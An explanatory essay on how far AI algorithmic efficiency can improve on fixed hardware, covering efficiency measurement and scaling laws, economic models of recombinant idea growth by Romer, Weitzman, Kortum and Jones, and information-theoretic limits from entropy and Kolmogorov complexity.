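# How far algorithms can improve: hard limits on efficiency and the open-ended supply of ideas

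## Fixed tasks, fixed hardware and how algorithmic efficiency is measured

AI systems learn a task by adjusting many numbers, called parameters, until their outputs fit a body of examples. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The number of operations needed to reach a given result has been falling for years because people keep finding better algorithms and better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that this number halves every eight to nine months for language models, the systems that predict and write text. People disagree about whether the decline can continue indefinitely or must reach a floor, partly because they measure different things.

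The question is how much a program can improve when the machine and the task are fixed. The machine keeps the same chips, memory and wiring, and the task might be predicting the next word of English text with a stated error. A programmer may change everything else, including the model's design, the way it trains and the examples it learns from.

### Counting the gains

For a textbook problem like sorting a list, computer scientists can express an algorithm's efficiency as a formula. Many simple sorting methods take on the order of n² steps for a list of n items, while quicksort takes about n log n on average, or roughly 50,000 times fewer steps for a million items. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, pointed out that this analysis is impractical for neural networks, whose answers are only approximate and whose problems have no clear measure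 of difficulty. They instead fixed a level of performance and defined algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computation a program needs to reach it on fixed hardware.

Hernandez and Brown chose as their fixed target the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test pictures. By 2019 a network could reach that accuracy with 44 times fewer FLOP, so algorithmic efficiency had risen 44-fold. This figure depends heavily on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training pictures. If its makers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain.

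They measured training efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to produce a model. Inference efficiency is how little it takes to run the model. The two often improve together, but not always by the same amount. If someone halves the size of a language model with no loss of performance, each word takes half as much computation to produce, so inference efficiency doubles. Training takes only a quarter as much computation, because by the usual rule for sizing models, a model half the size also needs half the data. Other kinds of improvement raise training and inference efficiency about equally, which is why Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings a twofold to fourfold gain in inference efficiency.

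Developers also trade training efficiency for inference efficiency. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they train small models on far more data than the training budget alone would justify, which takes more compute during training but less each time the model runs. Similar estimates can therefore measure different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three published estimates with nearly equal halving times and argues that two concern training and one concerns inference, with different causes behind each.

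Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance, whatever the computation. A child who can recognise a new animal after three pictures is a hundred times more sample-efficient than a program that needs three hundred, even if the child's brain does more work per picture. The split between data and work shows up in the AlexNet comparison. A 2014 network called GoogleNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the pictures, but each pass cost about 2.6 times as much, for a net gain of 4.3. (Repeated passes over the same pictures are not new data, so this is only a cousin of sample efficiency.)

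Researchers compare two algorithms using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the computation needed for the same performance. If the old algorithm takes three times as much computation as the new one to reach the same error, the gain is 3. The gain can change as models grow, and an improvement whose gain increases with the amount of computation is called scale-dependent. In an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an improvement has a gain of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

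Effective compute combines hardware and software in one number by multiplying physical computation by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP with algorithms 50 times more efficient than the reference algorithms has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what the reference algorithms would have needed for the same result. On a fixed machine, every increase in effective compute has to come from software.

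### What a better algorithm changes

For language models a formula shows where such gains can enter. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's error from its number of parameters and its amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, who fitted it in 2022 in the work behind a model called Chinchilla:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

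L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constants A and B set how much error comes from a model that is too small and from too little data. The exponents a and b set how fast those two errors shrink as N and D grow. In the original fit, a was 0.34 and b was 0.28, according to *Predict before you train* (2026). E is the irreducible loss, which remains even with unlimited parameters and data because text is not fully predictable. Researchers usually identify E with the entropy of text, the average number of bits needed to record each token. Training computation, C, is roughly proportional to N times D.

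A better algorithm can lower the constants A and B. If it halves both, then with the original exponents the same loss takes 7.7 times fewer parameters (2 to the power 1/0.34) and 11.9 times fewer tokens (2 to the power 1/0.28), so about 91 times less computation. This factor is the same for small and large models.

A better algorithm can also raise an exponent, and the gain then depends heavily on the size of the computing budget. If the programmer splits the budget between N and D in the best way, the two error terms together shrink in proportion to C to the power −p, where p = ab/(a + b), or about 0.15. Doubling p is far more than anyone should expect from a new algorithm, but it keeps the arithmetic easy. If one unit of computation is the budget at which the old and new algorithms do equally well, then with 1,000 units the new algorithm matches the old one with a million, a gain of 1,000.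 With a million units it matches the old one with a million million, a gain of a million. Below one unit it is worse than the old one.

Better data lets a model learn more from each token. If careful filtering doubles that amount, a model of the same size needs half as many tokens and so half the computation. Changing the text may also change its entropy, and therefore E, in which case the losses before and after the change can no longer be compared.

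*Fast and Simplex* (2025), which proposes a new component for language models, cites studies finding that most published techniques shift the scaling curve without changing its exponent. This is compatible with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which attributes most of the measured gain to a few changes whose benefits grow with scale. The many other ideas may each improve efficiency by only a small constant factor.

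The formula is a poor guide to where the limits lie. E should be a property of the text, but *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) got a higher E when it fitted the same law to models that generate text by a different method. Some of the fitted value must therefore come from the method or the data set. *Predict before you train* applied the law to particle physics, where the error floor is certainly above zero, but the fitted value was close to zero because the paper's runs were too far from the floor to locate it.

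The formula also fails at small scales. Its predicted loss goes to infinity as N or D approaches zero, but a model that has learned nothing has only the finite loss of an uninformed guess. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists six limiting behaviours that a scaling law should have and finds that the Chinchilla form lacks five. The paper's proposed replacement keeps the loss between E and the uninformed baseline, and reduces to the Chinchilla form when data are plentiful and the model sees each example once.

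### The downward limit and the upward limit

There are two limits on how much a program can improve. The downward limit is the least computation that can reach a fixed performance, and the upward limit is the best performance that a fixed amount of computation can give. If every improvement cut the computation needed by the same factor at every level of performance, the two limits would be nearly equivalent. A program that needs 91 times less computation for the old result could then use the original amount and perform as well as the old program would with 91 times as much.

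The two measures differ when the new algorithm has a steeper curve. Suppose the algorithm that doubles p runs on a budget of a million units. It performs as well as the old algorithm would with a million times more computation, a gain of six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But to match the old algorithm's performance on that budget, it needs 1,000 units, a saving of only three orders of magnitude. Even steeper curves widen the gap, because the first factor can grow without bound, while the saving in this example can never exceed a factor of a million, the size of the original budget.

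The same holds for any task. If a result takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, the computation it needs cannot fall by more than 25 orders of magnitude, since a program has to perform at least one operation, and the true minimum is presumably much higher. Forethought states that its estimate of the room left, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, concerns the upward direction. It adds in a footnote that the downward room could be much smaller, because nobody could train a human-level general AI with the computation that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, uses in a single forward pass (one run of the network, enough to produce one token).

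There is also a limit to how much better algorithms can improve a small machine's performance. Forethought's example is that no program will ever give a basic calculator the cognitive performance of a top human expert.

A large upward figure can also describe a fairly modest improvement. Using the original exponents, a thousandfold gain in effective compute removes about two-thirds of the reducible part of the loss, and nothing removes E. The unit stops working if a new kind of program performs better than the old kind could with any amount of compute, because the compute-equivalent gain is then infinite. This problem came up in the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, where one of its authors replied that a new paradigm might show more than ten orders of magnitude of progress in the old paradigm's units and only a couple in its own.

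A method that greatly reduces the computation needed to match an existing capability may not help developers reach new ones. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is the clearest case. DistilBERT, an early example that the research group Epoch AI cites in a 2026 newsletter essay, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, for 3% of the training computation. That 3% excludes the computation needed to train BERT in the first place. According to the essay, distillation does not let a developer whose largest training run was 10²⁵ FLOP reach new capabilities with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

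This matters for reading the historical record, because the downward direction is much easier to measure. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* separates "catch-up", how quickly the computation needed for an existing capability falls, from progress at the frontier. Measuring catch-up requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training computation. To measure progress at the frontier, researchers also have to extrapolate from smaller runs what the old algorithms would have achieved with amounts of computation that nobody tried.

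### What fixed hardware excludes

Much of the fall in the cost of AI came from sources other than better algorithms. In the AlexNet comparison, algorithmic efficiency rose 44-fold while Moore's law (the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years) contributed another factor of 11, for a combined gain of nearly 500-fold. Dollar costs reflect other factors too. Hernandez and Brown cite a contest in which the price of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, while the FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell about tenfold. Better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the chips also lowered the price.

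A program that makes fuller use of the chips finishes sooner on the same machine without performing fewer operations, so a count of FLOP doesn't capture this software gain. But the gain is bounded. Chips working at 40% of capacity, for example, can speed up by at most a factor of 2.5.

Future hardware gains may be enormous. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate sources of effective compute. Its rough estimate for chip technology is about 2 orders of magnitude with present methods and 6 if chips approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit. Making and powering more chips could add about 5 using energy captured on Earth, and a further 9 using the whole output of the sun. Hardware therefore accounts for about 20 of the 33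 orders of magnitude in the paper's total, none of which are available on one fixed machine.

### Why the limit matters

If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, they can rewrite software much faster than anyone can build chip factories, so for a time progress might come from software alone. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when such progress would speed itself up with no growth in human labour or computation. A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency must raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, counting all the feedback through more capable AI. This condition can be used to judge whether progress is accelerating at a particular moment, but not where it stops. In the standard growth model that Forethought starts from, software that meets the condition becomes infinitely good in finite time, so Forethought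 has to add a ceiling as a separate assumption. How far AI could go on software alone depends on where the actual limit is.

One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The cap would keep dangerous systems out of reach only while building them takes more compute than that, so its effectiveness depends on how far better algorithms can reduce the compute required.

There are three broad views on how far algorithms can improve. Some people think hard limits constrain progress, because any fixed task on fixed hardware requires a minimum of information, memory and computation. Others accept that a limit exists but think it is many orders of magnitude away. Still others think ideas for better algorithms won't run out, because each new idea can be combined with all the earlier ones.

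## The argument that ideas for better algorithms will not run out

The claim that ideas cannot run out comes from the economics of growth, as a response to an old worry about finite resources. Paul Romer, who won a Nobel prize for putting ideas at the centre of growth theory, argued that people become richer mainly by finding better recipes for the same materials, and that nobody could ever try all the possible recipes. An algorithm is fairly literally a recipe, and a fixed machine is a fixed set of materials, so the argument applies easily to algorithms. But it is easier to show that untried combinations are plentiful than to show that people who keep trying them will keep finding better ones.

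### How many recipes there are

Romer's best-known illustration is a child's chemistry set. He observed that its ingredients can be combined in more ways than there are atoms in the universe, according to Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022). A set of 266 ingredients is enough if each one is either in or out of a mixture.

In *The Deep Structure of Economic Growth*, Romer did a similar count with the periodic table, which has about a hundred elements. There are 100 × 99 recipes that use two elements, as bronze does, and more than 94 million that use four. With ten elements, there are more recipes than seconds since the big bang. These figures count copper with tin and tin with copper as different recipes. Removing the duplicates hardly weakens the point, since there are still 3.9 million four-element mixtures, and it takes 16 elements for the count to exceed the number of seconds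 since the big bang.

In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, an encyclopedia version of the argument, Romer also counts the proportions in which elements can be mixed. If each of four elements can enter in one to ten parts, there are about 330 billion recipes, and laboratories testing a thousand a day would need nearly a million years to try them all (or about 37,000 years if duplicates are excluded). Chemists can also vary temperature, pressure and molecular structure. In an interview excerpt that Solman (2010) published in *A Few More Thoughts on 'Rational Optimism'*, Romer concluded that people will not run out of important things to discover before the sun dies in 5 or 10 billion years.

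Romer gave examples of mixtures that turned out surprisingly well, such as bronze and a compound of copper, yttrium, barium and oxygen that superconducts at far higher temperatures than anyone had thought possible. But the number of possible mixtures doesn't show how common such successes are.

### Breeding new ideas from old ones

Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) turned the count into a model of growth. Weitzman compared research to an agricultural station that breeds better plants by crossing the varieties it already has. A researcher tries to combine two existing ideas and sometimes gets a viable new one, which can then be combined with others. Weitzman's example was Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials as the filament of a light bulb. Once the bulb existed, inventors could combine it with other things to make desk lamps and headlights.

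*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 different pairs. If 1% of pairs are viable, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and these yield another 61 ideas. For a few periods this looks like ordinary exponential growth, but there are 1.6 million untested pairs by period 5 and 153 million in period 6.

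In exponential growth, the stock multiplies by the same factor every round because each member produces the same number of new ones. In Weitzman's process, each idea can be paired with more others as the stock grows, so the factor rises. The number of pairs is about half the square of the number of ideas, so once the stock is large, each round nearly doubles the number of digits in the count of ideas.

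In the essay's example, this explosion happens only if more than about 0.5% of pairs are viable. At 0.4%, the hundred ideas yield about 20 more, then 9, then 4, and the process stops at about 138 ideas, when every pair has been tested. So ideas can run out in a model where new ones come only from pairs and each pair is tried only once.

Combinations of three or more parts make that much less likely. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that lies one step away from what already exists. The car headlight entered the adjacent possible when there were both cars and light bulbs, and each new invention brings further ones within reach. In 2022 Marina Cortês, Kauffman, Andrew Liddle and Lee Smolin studied an equation for this process:

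$$M_{t+1} = M_t(1-\mu) + \sum_{i=1}^{M_t} \alpha_i \binom{M_t}{i}$$

Here M is the number of things that exist at step t, and μ is the fraction of them that disappears at each step. The binomial term is the number of ways to pick i things out of M, and αᵢ is the chance that such a combination yields something new. This chance normally falls as i rises, because most large combinations are useless. The case i = 1 stands for modifying a single thing.

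Cortês and the others found that the typical result is a long plateau followed by an explosion. To see why, suppose nothing disappears and every extra component makes success a hundred times less likely, so α is 0.01ⁱ. The sum then equals 1.01ᴹ − 1. With 100 things in existence, a step adds fewer than two new ones. With 500 it adds about 144, and with 1,000 about 21,000. The step after that would add more than 10⁹⁰.

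*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a 2019 paper in which Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman used the same idea to explain the industrial revolution. In their model, people tinker at random with whatever is around them and notice when something works. They argue that this tinkering was bound to produce slow growth for a very long time and then an industrial revolution somewhere, though the model does not explain why Britain came first.

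Nobody can make 10⁹⁰ things, so something other than the supply of combinations has to limit growth. Weitzman argued that the limit is our capacity to process ideas into usable form. If testing one pair costs a million dollars, the whole US economy of 2020, at $21 trillion, could pay for 21 million tests a year. That would cover the 1.6 million pairs of period 5, but not the 153 million of period 6. From then on, growth depends on how much people can spend on testing. Each successful idea earns only a limited amount of money for further tests, so growth slows to an exponential rate.

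Weitzman's model therefore supports the claim that combinations will not run out, but it also makes that claim less important, because the number of untried combinations has no effect on the long-run growth rate. Even the steady growth depends on the assumption that the share of viable pairs stays constant. If ideas get harder to combine as they become more complicated, growth in the model can stop.

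### The best of many draws

In Weitzman's model, an idea is either viable or useless, but algorithms vary in quality, and a developer has little use for any training method except the best one available. Samuel Kortum's model of research fits this better, because only the best technique matters in it.

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) reports that US research employment rose sixfold over four decades while the rates of patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant, and it offers a model to explain why. In the model, researchers draw new techniques at random from a fixed pool and get a patent when a draw beats everything found so far. As the best technique improves, fewer draws beat it, so a constant flow of patents requires more and more researchers.

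*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an earlier version, explains that this requires a pool with a Pareto tail, in which the chance that a draw exceeds some high level x is x to the power −b. (This b is unrelated to the exponent in the scaling law.) With b = 2, one draw in a hundred exceeds 10 and one in ten thousand exceeds 100. If patents arrive at a constant rate and productivity grows by a constant percentage, the average patent must improve on its predecessor by a constant percentage, however good the predecessor is, and this holds only if the pool has such a tail.

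The best of K draws lies roughly at the level that only one draw in K exceeds. The share of draws above x is x^(−b), and setting this equal to 1/K gives x = K^(1/b). With b = 2, 100 times as many draws make the best one about 10 times better. If the number of draws grows exponentially, the quality of the best one also grows exponentially, at 1/b times the rate.

A Pareto tail is a strong assumption, since it means that extraordinarily good techniques are fairly common. Many familiar distributions, including the normal distribution, have much thinner tails. If the tail is exponential and the number of draws grows exponentially, the best technique improves by the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth falls towards zero. Kortum's model also leaves out Romer's combinations, because its researchers each make one draw at a time.

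### Jones's theorem

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reintroduced combinations. As in Kortum's model, each recipe in Jones's model is a draw from a fixed pool, but the number of recipes is the number of ways to combine a set of ingredients.

The derivation starts with K recipes whose qualities are independent draws. F̄(x) is the chance that a recipe is at least as good as x, and Z is the quality of the best of the K recipes. As K grows, Z rises and F̄(Z), the chance that the next recipe beats the record, falls. Jones's theorem concerns the product of K and F̄(Z).

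Take any number m smaller than K. The product is at least m exactly when Z is no higher than the level that a single recipe exceeds with probability m/K. For that to happen, all K recipes must fall below that level, and each does so with probability 1 − m/K. So

$$\Pr\left[K\,\bar F(Z) \ge m\right] = \left(1-\frac{m}{K}\right)^{K} \longrightarrow e^{-m}$$

as K becomes large. The right-hand side no longer contains K or anything about the pool. The product therefore settles into a fixed distribution with an average of 1, whatever the qualities of the recipes look like. Jones compares this to weather records. After K days of measurements in a climate that isn't changing, the chance that today sets a new record high is 1/K, in any climate.

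Once the product has settled near 1, the shape of the tail determines how fast the record rises. For a thin exponential tail, F̄(x) is e to the power −θx, where a larger θ means a thinner tail. Setting K times F̄(Z) equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives Z ≈ (ln K)/θ. The best recipe therefore improves only with the logarithm of the number of tries, the same disappointing result as before.

But the number of recipes is itself explosive. If each of N ingredients can be in or out, K = 2^N, and the logarithm of K is N times ln 2, or about 0.69 N. Therefore

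$$Z \approx \frac{0.69}{\theta}\,N$$

and the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. Fifty ingredients make about 10¹⁵ recipes, and a hundred make about 10³⁰. The average recipe has a quality of 1/θ, so the best of the first collection is about 35 times as good as the average and the best of the second about 69 times as good. It took a million billion times more recipes to make the best one twice as good, but it took only twice as many ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows by 3% a year, so does the quality of the best recipe, and it can continue doing so indefinitely without a Pareto tail.

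The result depends a good deal on the distribution's tail. The multiples below are approximate and use the standard form of each distribution, with b = 2 for the Pareto.

| Tail, from thinnest to thickest | Improvement in the best recipe from 50 to 100 ingredients | Growth of the best recipe if ingredients grow exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (used for human lifespans) | 1.2 times | Linear, so the growth rate fades |
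| Normal | 1.4 times | Exponential, at half the rate of ingredients |
| Exponential | 2 times | Exponential, at the same rate as ingredients |
| Lognormal | More than 30 times | Faster than exponential |
| Pareto | About 30 million times | Explosive |

All five tails are unbounded above. The theorem also covers pools with a best possible recipe, but in those pools the record can only rise slowly towards that maximum.

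Jones also treats the quality of each recipe as independent of the others, though recipes that share most of their ingredients will often perform alike. Jones expects the result to hold if this similarity falls quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients, but leaves the question to future work. This could matter quite a lot for algorithms, because two training methods that differ in one setting usually produce similar models.

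### Chicken ice cream

When Romer presented these calculations at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof is said to have agreed that the number of combinations is huge, but asked whether most of them aren't like chicken ice cream. This objection is serious in Weitzman's model, where the process can stop if too small a share of pairs is viable. Jones's model already assumes that most combinations are poor and a few are good, and only the best one matters.

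The formula shows that bad recipes make little difference. Suppose that 999 out of every thousand recipes are worthless and the rest follow the exponential tail. That divides K by a thousand, or about 2¹⁰, which has the same effect as losing ten ingredients. If only one recipe in a million is any good, the effect is the same as losing about twenty. A researcher with a hundred ingredients would then do as well as one with eighty ingredients and no worthless recipes. The objection holds only if the worthless share keeps growing with the number of ingredients. If each new ingredient doubled the number of recipes but halved the share worth eating, the number of good recipes would never increase.

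Nobody can cook 10³⁰ dishes, so people still need a way to find the good ones. Jones suggests that they discard the hopeless combinations almost at once and spend time only on the promising ones, as chess grandmasters do when choosing a move. The mathematician Henri Poincaré similarly wrote that sterile combinations never even enter the inventor's mind. In the simplest version of Jones's model, the number of record-breaking ideas per researcher is constant, which seems a manageable workload. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that if testing each combination used real resources, progress in the model would slow down. Weitzman's processing limit would then apply to Jones's researchers too.

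### Patents, papers and drugs

Jones's model and Kortum's can both produce steady growth, but they predict different numbers of record-breaking ideas. In Kortum's model, which has a Pareto tail, each record-breaking idea improves on the last by a large percentage, so a constant number per year is enough. Jones's model has a thin tail, so the typical record-breaking idea is only slightly better than the last, and steady growth requires an exponentially rising number of them.

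Kortum had good reason to expect a constant flow, because the US patent office granted about 40,000 patents to American inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. But by 2019 that had risen to 186,000, or 390,000 with foreign inventors included. Kortum had left foreign inventors out and noted that the total would show an upward trend. Jones thinks the total is the better measure, since a country benefits from ideas wherever they come from. He calculates that in Kortum's model the rise in patents should have made the economy grow eight times as fast, but growth did not increase by anything close to that.

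Changes in patent law may have inflated the numbers, so Jones also looked at other measures, including a count of "breakthrough" patents. A team led by Bryan Kelly identified these by using machine learning to find patents whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The count rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Between 1950 and 2002 it grew by 3.9% a year, or 2.0% without computers and electronics. Academic publications have grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database. These trends fit the thin-tailed model better than Kortum's, but neither model predicts that the number of breakthrough patents would stay fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rise sharply.

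Newer data also suggest that ideas are not running out. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched patents to the records of US firms and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s a firm that spent 1% more on research got about 0.26% more patents, and by the 2010s it got 0.48% more. But the firms' average growth, after allowing for their patents, declined. This is a reason for caution about all these counts. A rising number of ideas is what we would expect if ideas were plentiful, but most of them could still be worth little.

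Patents also give more direct evidence that inventors work by combining existing technologies. Jones reports that Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas found that about half of US patents in the 1800s rested on a new combination of existing technologies, and that more than three-quarters did in recent decades. More than 80% of all the technologies ever developed still appear in new patents, so old technologies seem to stay useful for a very long time.

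Patent classes are only a rough guide to what an invention contains. Chemistry allows a cleaner test. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined groups from earlier drugs in new ways, while 13% introduced a new group, and that second share was falling. In a growth model that Teng fitted to these data, removing recombination cuts growth by 80% at first and eventually to zero, because new building blocks get harder to find. This is only one class of drugs, but it is about the best evidence there is that recombination can sustain progress in a field when new building blocks are scarce.

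### A language model as a recipe

There are even more possible programs than chemical recipes. A fixed machine can hold only finitely many programs, but one gigabyte of memory can hold any of 2 to the power of 8 billion different strings of bits, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. Nobody will exhaust those, so the question is whether people find good programs by combining parts of earlier ones.

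DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example because the company published the design. The model is built on the transformer, which a team at Google put together in 2017. The transformer's central part is attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh the other words in a text while it processes one of them. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had introduced attention in 2014 as an addition to a recurrent translation network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. The Google team kept attention but removed the recurrence. They also used residual connections, shortcuts between layers that had made very deep image classifiers trainable in 2015.

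The other main ingredient, the mixture of experts, is older. Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton proposed it in 1991 as a group of small networks with a gate that selects which should handle each input. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google placed a layer of up to thousands of experts inside a recurrent language model and had the gate pick only a few for each word. When transformers replaced recurrent networks, researchers moved the expert layers into them. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the gate picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one more expert processes every token. As a result, each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters and takes roughly one-eighteenth of the computation it would take if it used them all.

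Smaller parts have equally mixed origins. The method that splits text into tokens comes from a file-compression technique that Philip Gage published in 1994. DeepSeek's engineers saved memory by compressing the stored results of attention with a low-rank approximation, a standard tool of linear algebra.

The combination needed one more part to work, a way to balance the load among experts, because a gate without one tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others untrained. The finished model then became part of a new combination. In January 2025, DeepSeek combined the model's base version with reinforcement learning, a decades-old method of training by reward, to produce the reasoning model R1.

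How fast such combinations improve efficiency depends on how their gains accumulate. In Jones's model with an exponential tail, efficiency is proportional to the number of ingredients. The computation that language models need is estimated to halve every eight to nine months. To match that rate, researchers would have to double the number of ingredients they have explored in the same time, which is a demanding pace. But gains in machine learning often multiply. If each new technique makes training 1.2 times as efficient regardless of the others, fifty of them make it about 9,000 times as efficient, and researchers would need only about four new ones every eight or nine months to match the estimated rate. Many techniques overlap, for example because they fix the same instability, so the number needed presumably lies between these two cases.

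The measured gains also suggest that good ideas in this field vary more in size than Jones's thin tail implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain to a few changes, including the move from recurrent networks to transformers. A few very large successes among many small ones look more like draws from Kortum's Pareto tail. If ideas do follow that distribution and its tail has no upper end, efficiency could keep rising exponentially as long as the number of experiments also rose exponentially, even without a combinatorial explosion.

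## The limits of compression: how small a capable system can be

In Kortum's and Jones's models, quality can rise forever because there is no best idea, but a fixed task on a fixed machine does have a best possible program. Memory is the easiest limit to see. A program that can name the capital of every country has to store those names in some form, using at least as many bits as it takes to tell them apart.

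### Entropy and the source-coding theorem

The mathematician Claude Shannon made this limit exact in 1948. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a fair coin flip carries 1 bit and a one-in-eight event carries 3. Entropy is the average over all outcomes:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

Suppose a weather station reports sun half the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each. Codes of equal length would take 2 bits a day. If the station sends 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow, it needs 1.75 bits on average, which is exactly the entropy of this distribution. By Shannon's source-coding theorem, no lossless code can average fewer bits than the entropy, but codes for long runs of outcomes can come arbitrarily close to it. The station uses fewer bits on sunny days only by using more on rainy and snowy ones.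 Similarly, no lossless compressor can shrink every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones.

### Why a predictor is a compressor

A compressor needs good probabilities to approach the entropy, and a language model supplies them for text. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns them into a code. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next words in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The sender keeps the piece that belongs to the actual next word, divides that piece again, and so on. Any number inside the last piece identifies the whole text, because a receiver with the same model can make the same divisions and see where the number falls.

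If a model gives the three words of "the cat sat" probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, the last piece is 1/64 wide, and it takes about 6 binary digits to pick out a number inside it. A better model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 needs only about 3. In general, according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), each token adds its own term to the code, so a text of n tokens takes about this many bits:

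$$\log_2\frac{1}{p_1} + \log_2\frac{1}{p_2} + \dots + \log_2\frac{1}{p_n}$$

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. The average of this per token is the loss in the scaling law, apart from the choice of unit. Training a language model therefore also produces a text compressor, and the entropy of text sets a lower limit on both the model's loss and the average compressed size.

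In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla as a compressor. It reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip, a common compressor. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it also outperformed specialised image and audio formats. In the paper's full results, it reduced image patches to 48.0%, compared with 58.5% for PNG, and speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. The abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.

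The audio result has not held up well at higher quality. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) found in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* that Llama 2, another text model, did worse than FLAC on all but one data set. Models they trained on audio beat FLAC by 18% on average for 16-bit recordings but fell 9% short for 24-bit ones. The researchers suggest that the last few bits of a 24-bit recording are largely inaudible noise, which FLAC may already compress nearly as well as possible, since no predictor, however large, can compress pure noise.

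These comparisons leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's weights (the stored values of its parameters) take up 140 gigabytes, so the compressed Wikipedia file and the model together are 140 times larger than the original. With the weights included, a transformer with 3.2 million parameters did much better, at 17.7% of the original size. Newer records have the same problem. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) compressed *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to 11.5% of its size, about a third of what gzip needs, but the model's weights are about 3,000 times larger than the book. The model had presumably also seen the book during training.

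The compression program NNCP avoids sending the weights by starting with an untrained network and training it on the text as it compresses. The receiver repeats the same training while decompressing, so a short program and a lot of computation replace a large file of weights. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the top two entries in the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which counts the size of the decompressor, are variants of the programs CMIX and NNCP.

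### The shortest program

Entropy describes a random source. Kolmogorov complexity is the corresponding measure for a single object, and it is the length of the shortest program that outputs that object. The first million digits of pi have very low complexity because a few lines of code can generate them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

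The same idea applies to tasks. If any program can pass a given test on a given machine, there is a shortest one that can, because lengths are whole numbers. But no general method can find it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites Kolmogorov's 1965 work for the fact that his measure of complexity is uncomputable. To prove this, suppose a program of 100,000 bits could compute the complexity of any string. With a few extra lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The extended program would be little more than 100,000 bits long, but it would print a string that, by definition, no program under a million bits can print. So the original program cannot exist.

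Gregory Chaitin used a similar argument to show that proofs are limited in the same way. For any sound system of axioms, there is some length beyond which the system cannot prove that any particular string requires a program that long. People can therefore show that a program is not the shortest by finding a shorter one, but in general they cannot prove that it is.

Fixing the machine and setting a deadline removes the logical obstacle to finding the shortest program, because one could in principle run every program shorter than the best known one until time ran out. In practice, there are far too many to run. The theory shows that every task has a minimum program size, but not how far today's programs are above it.

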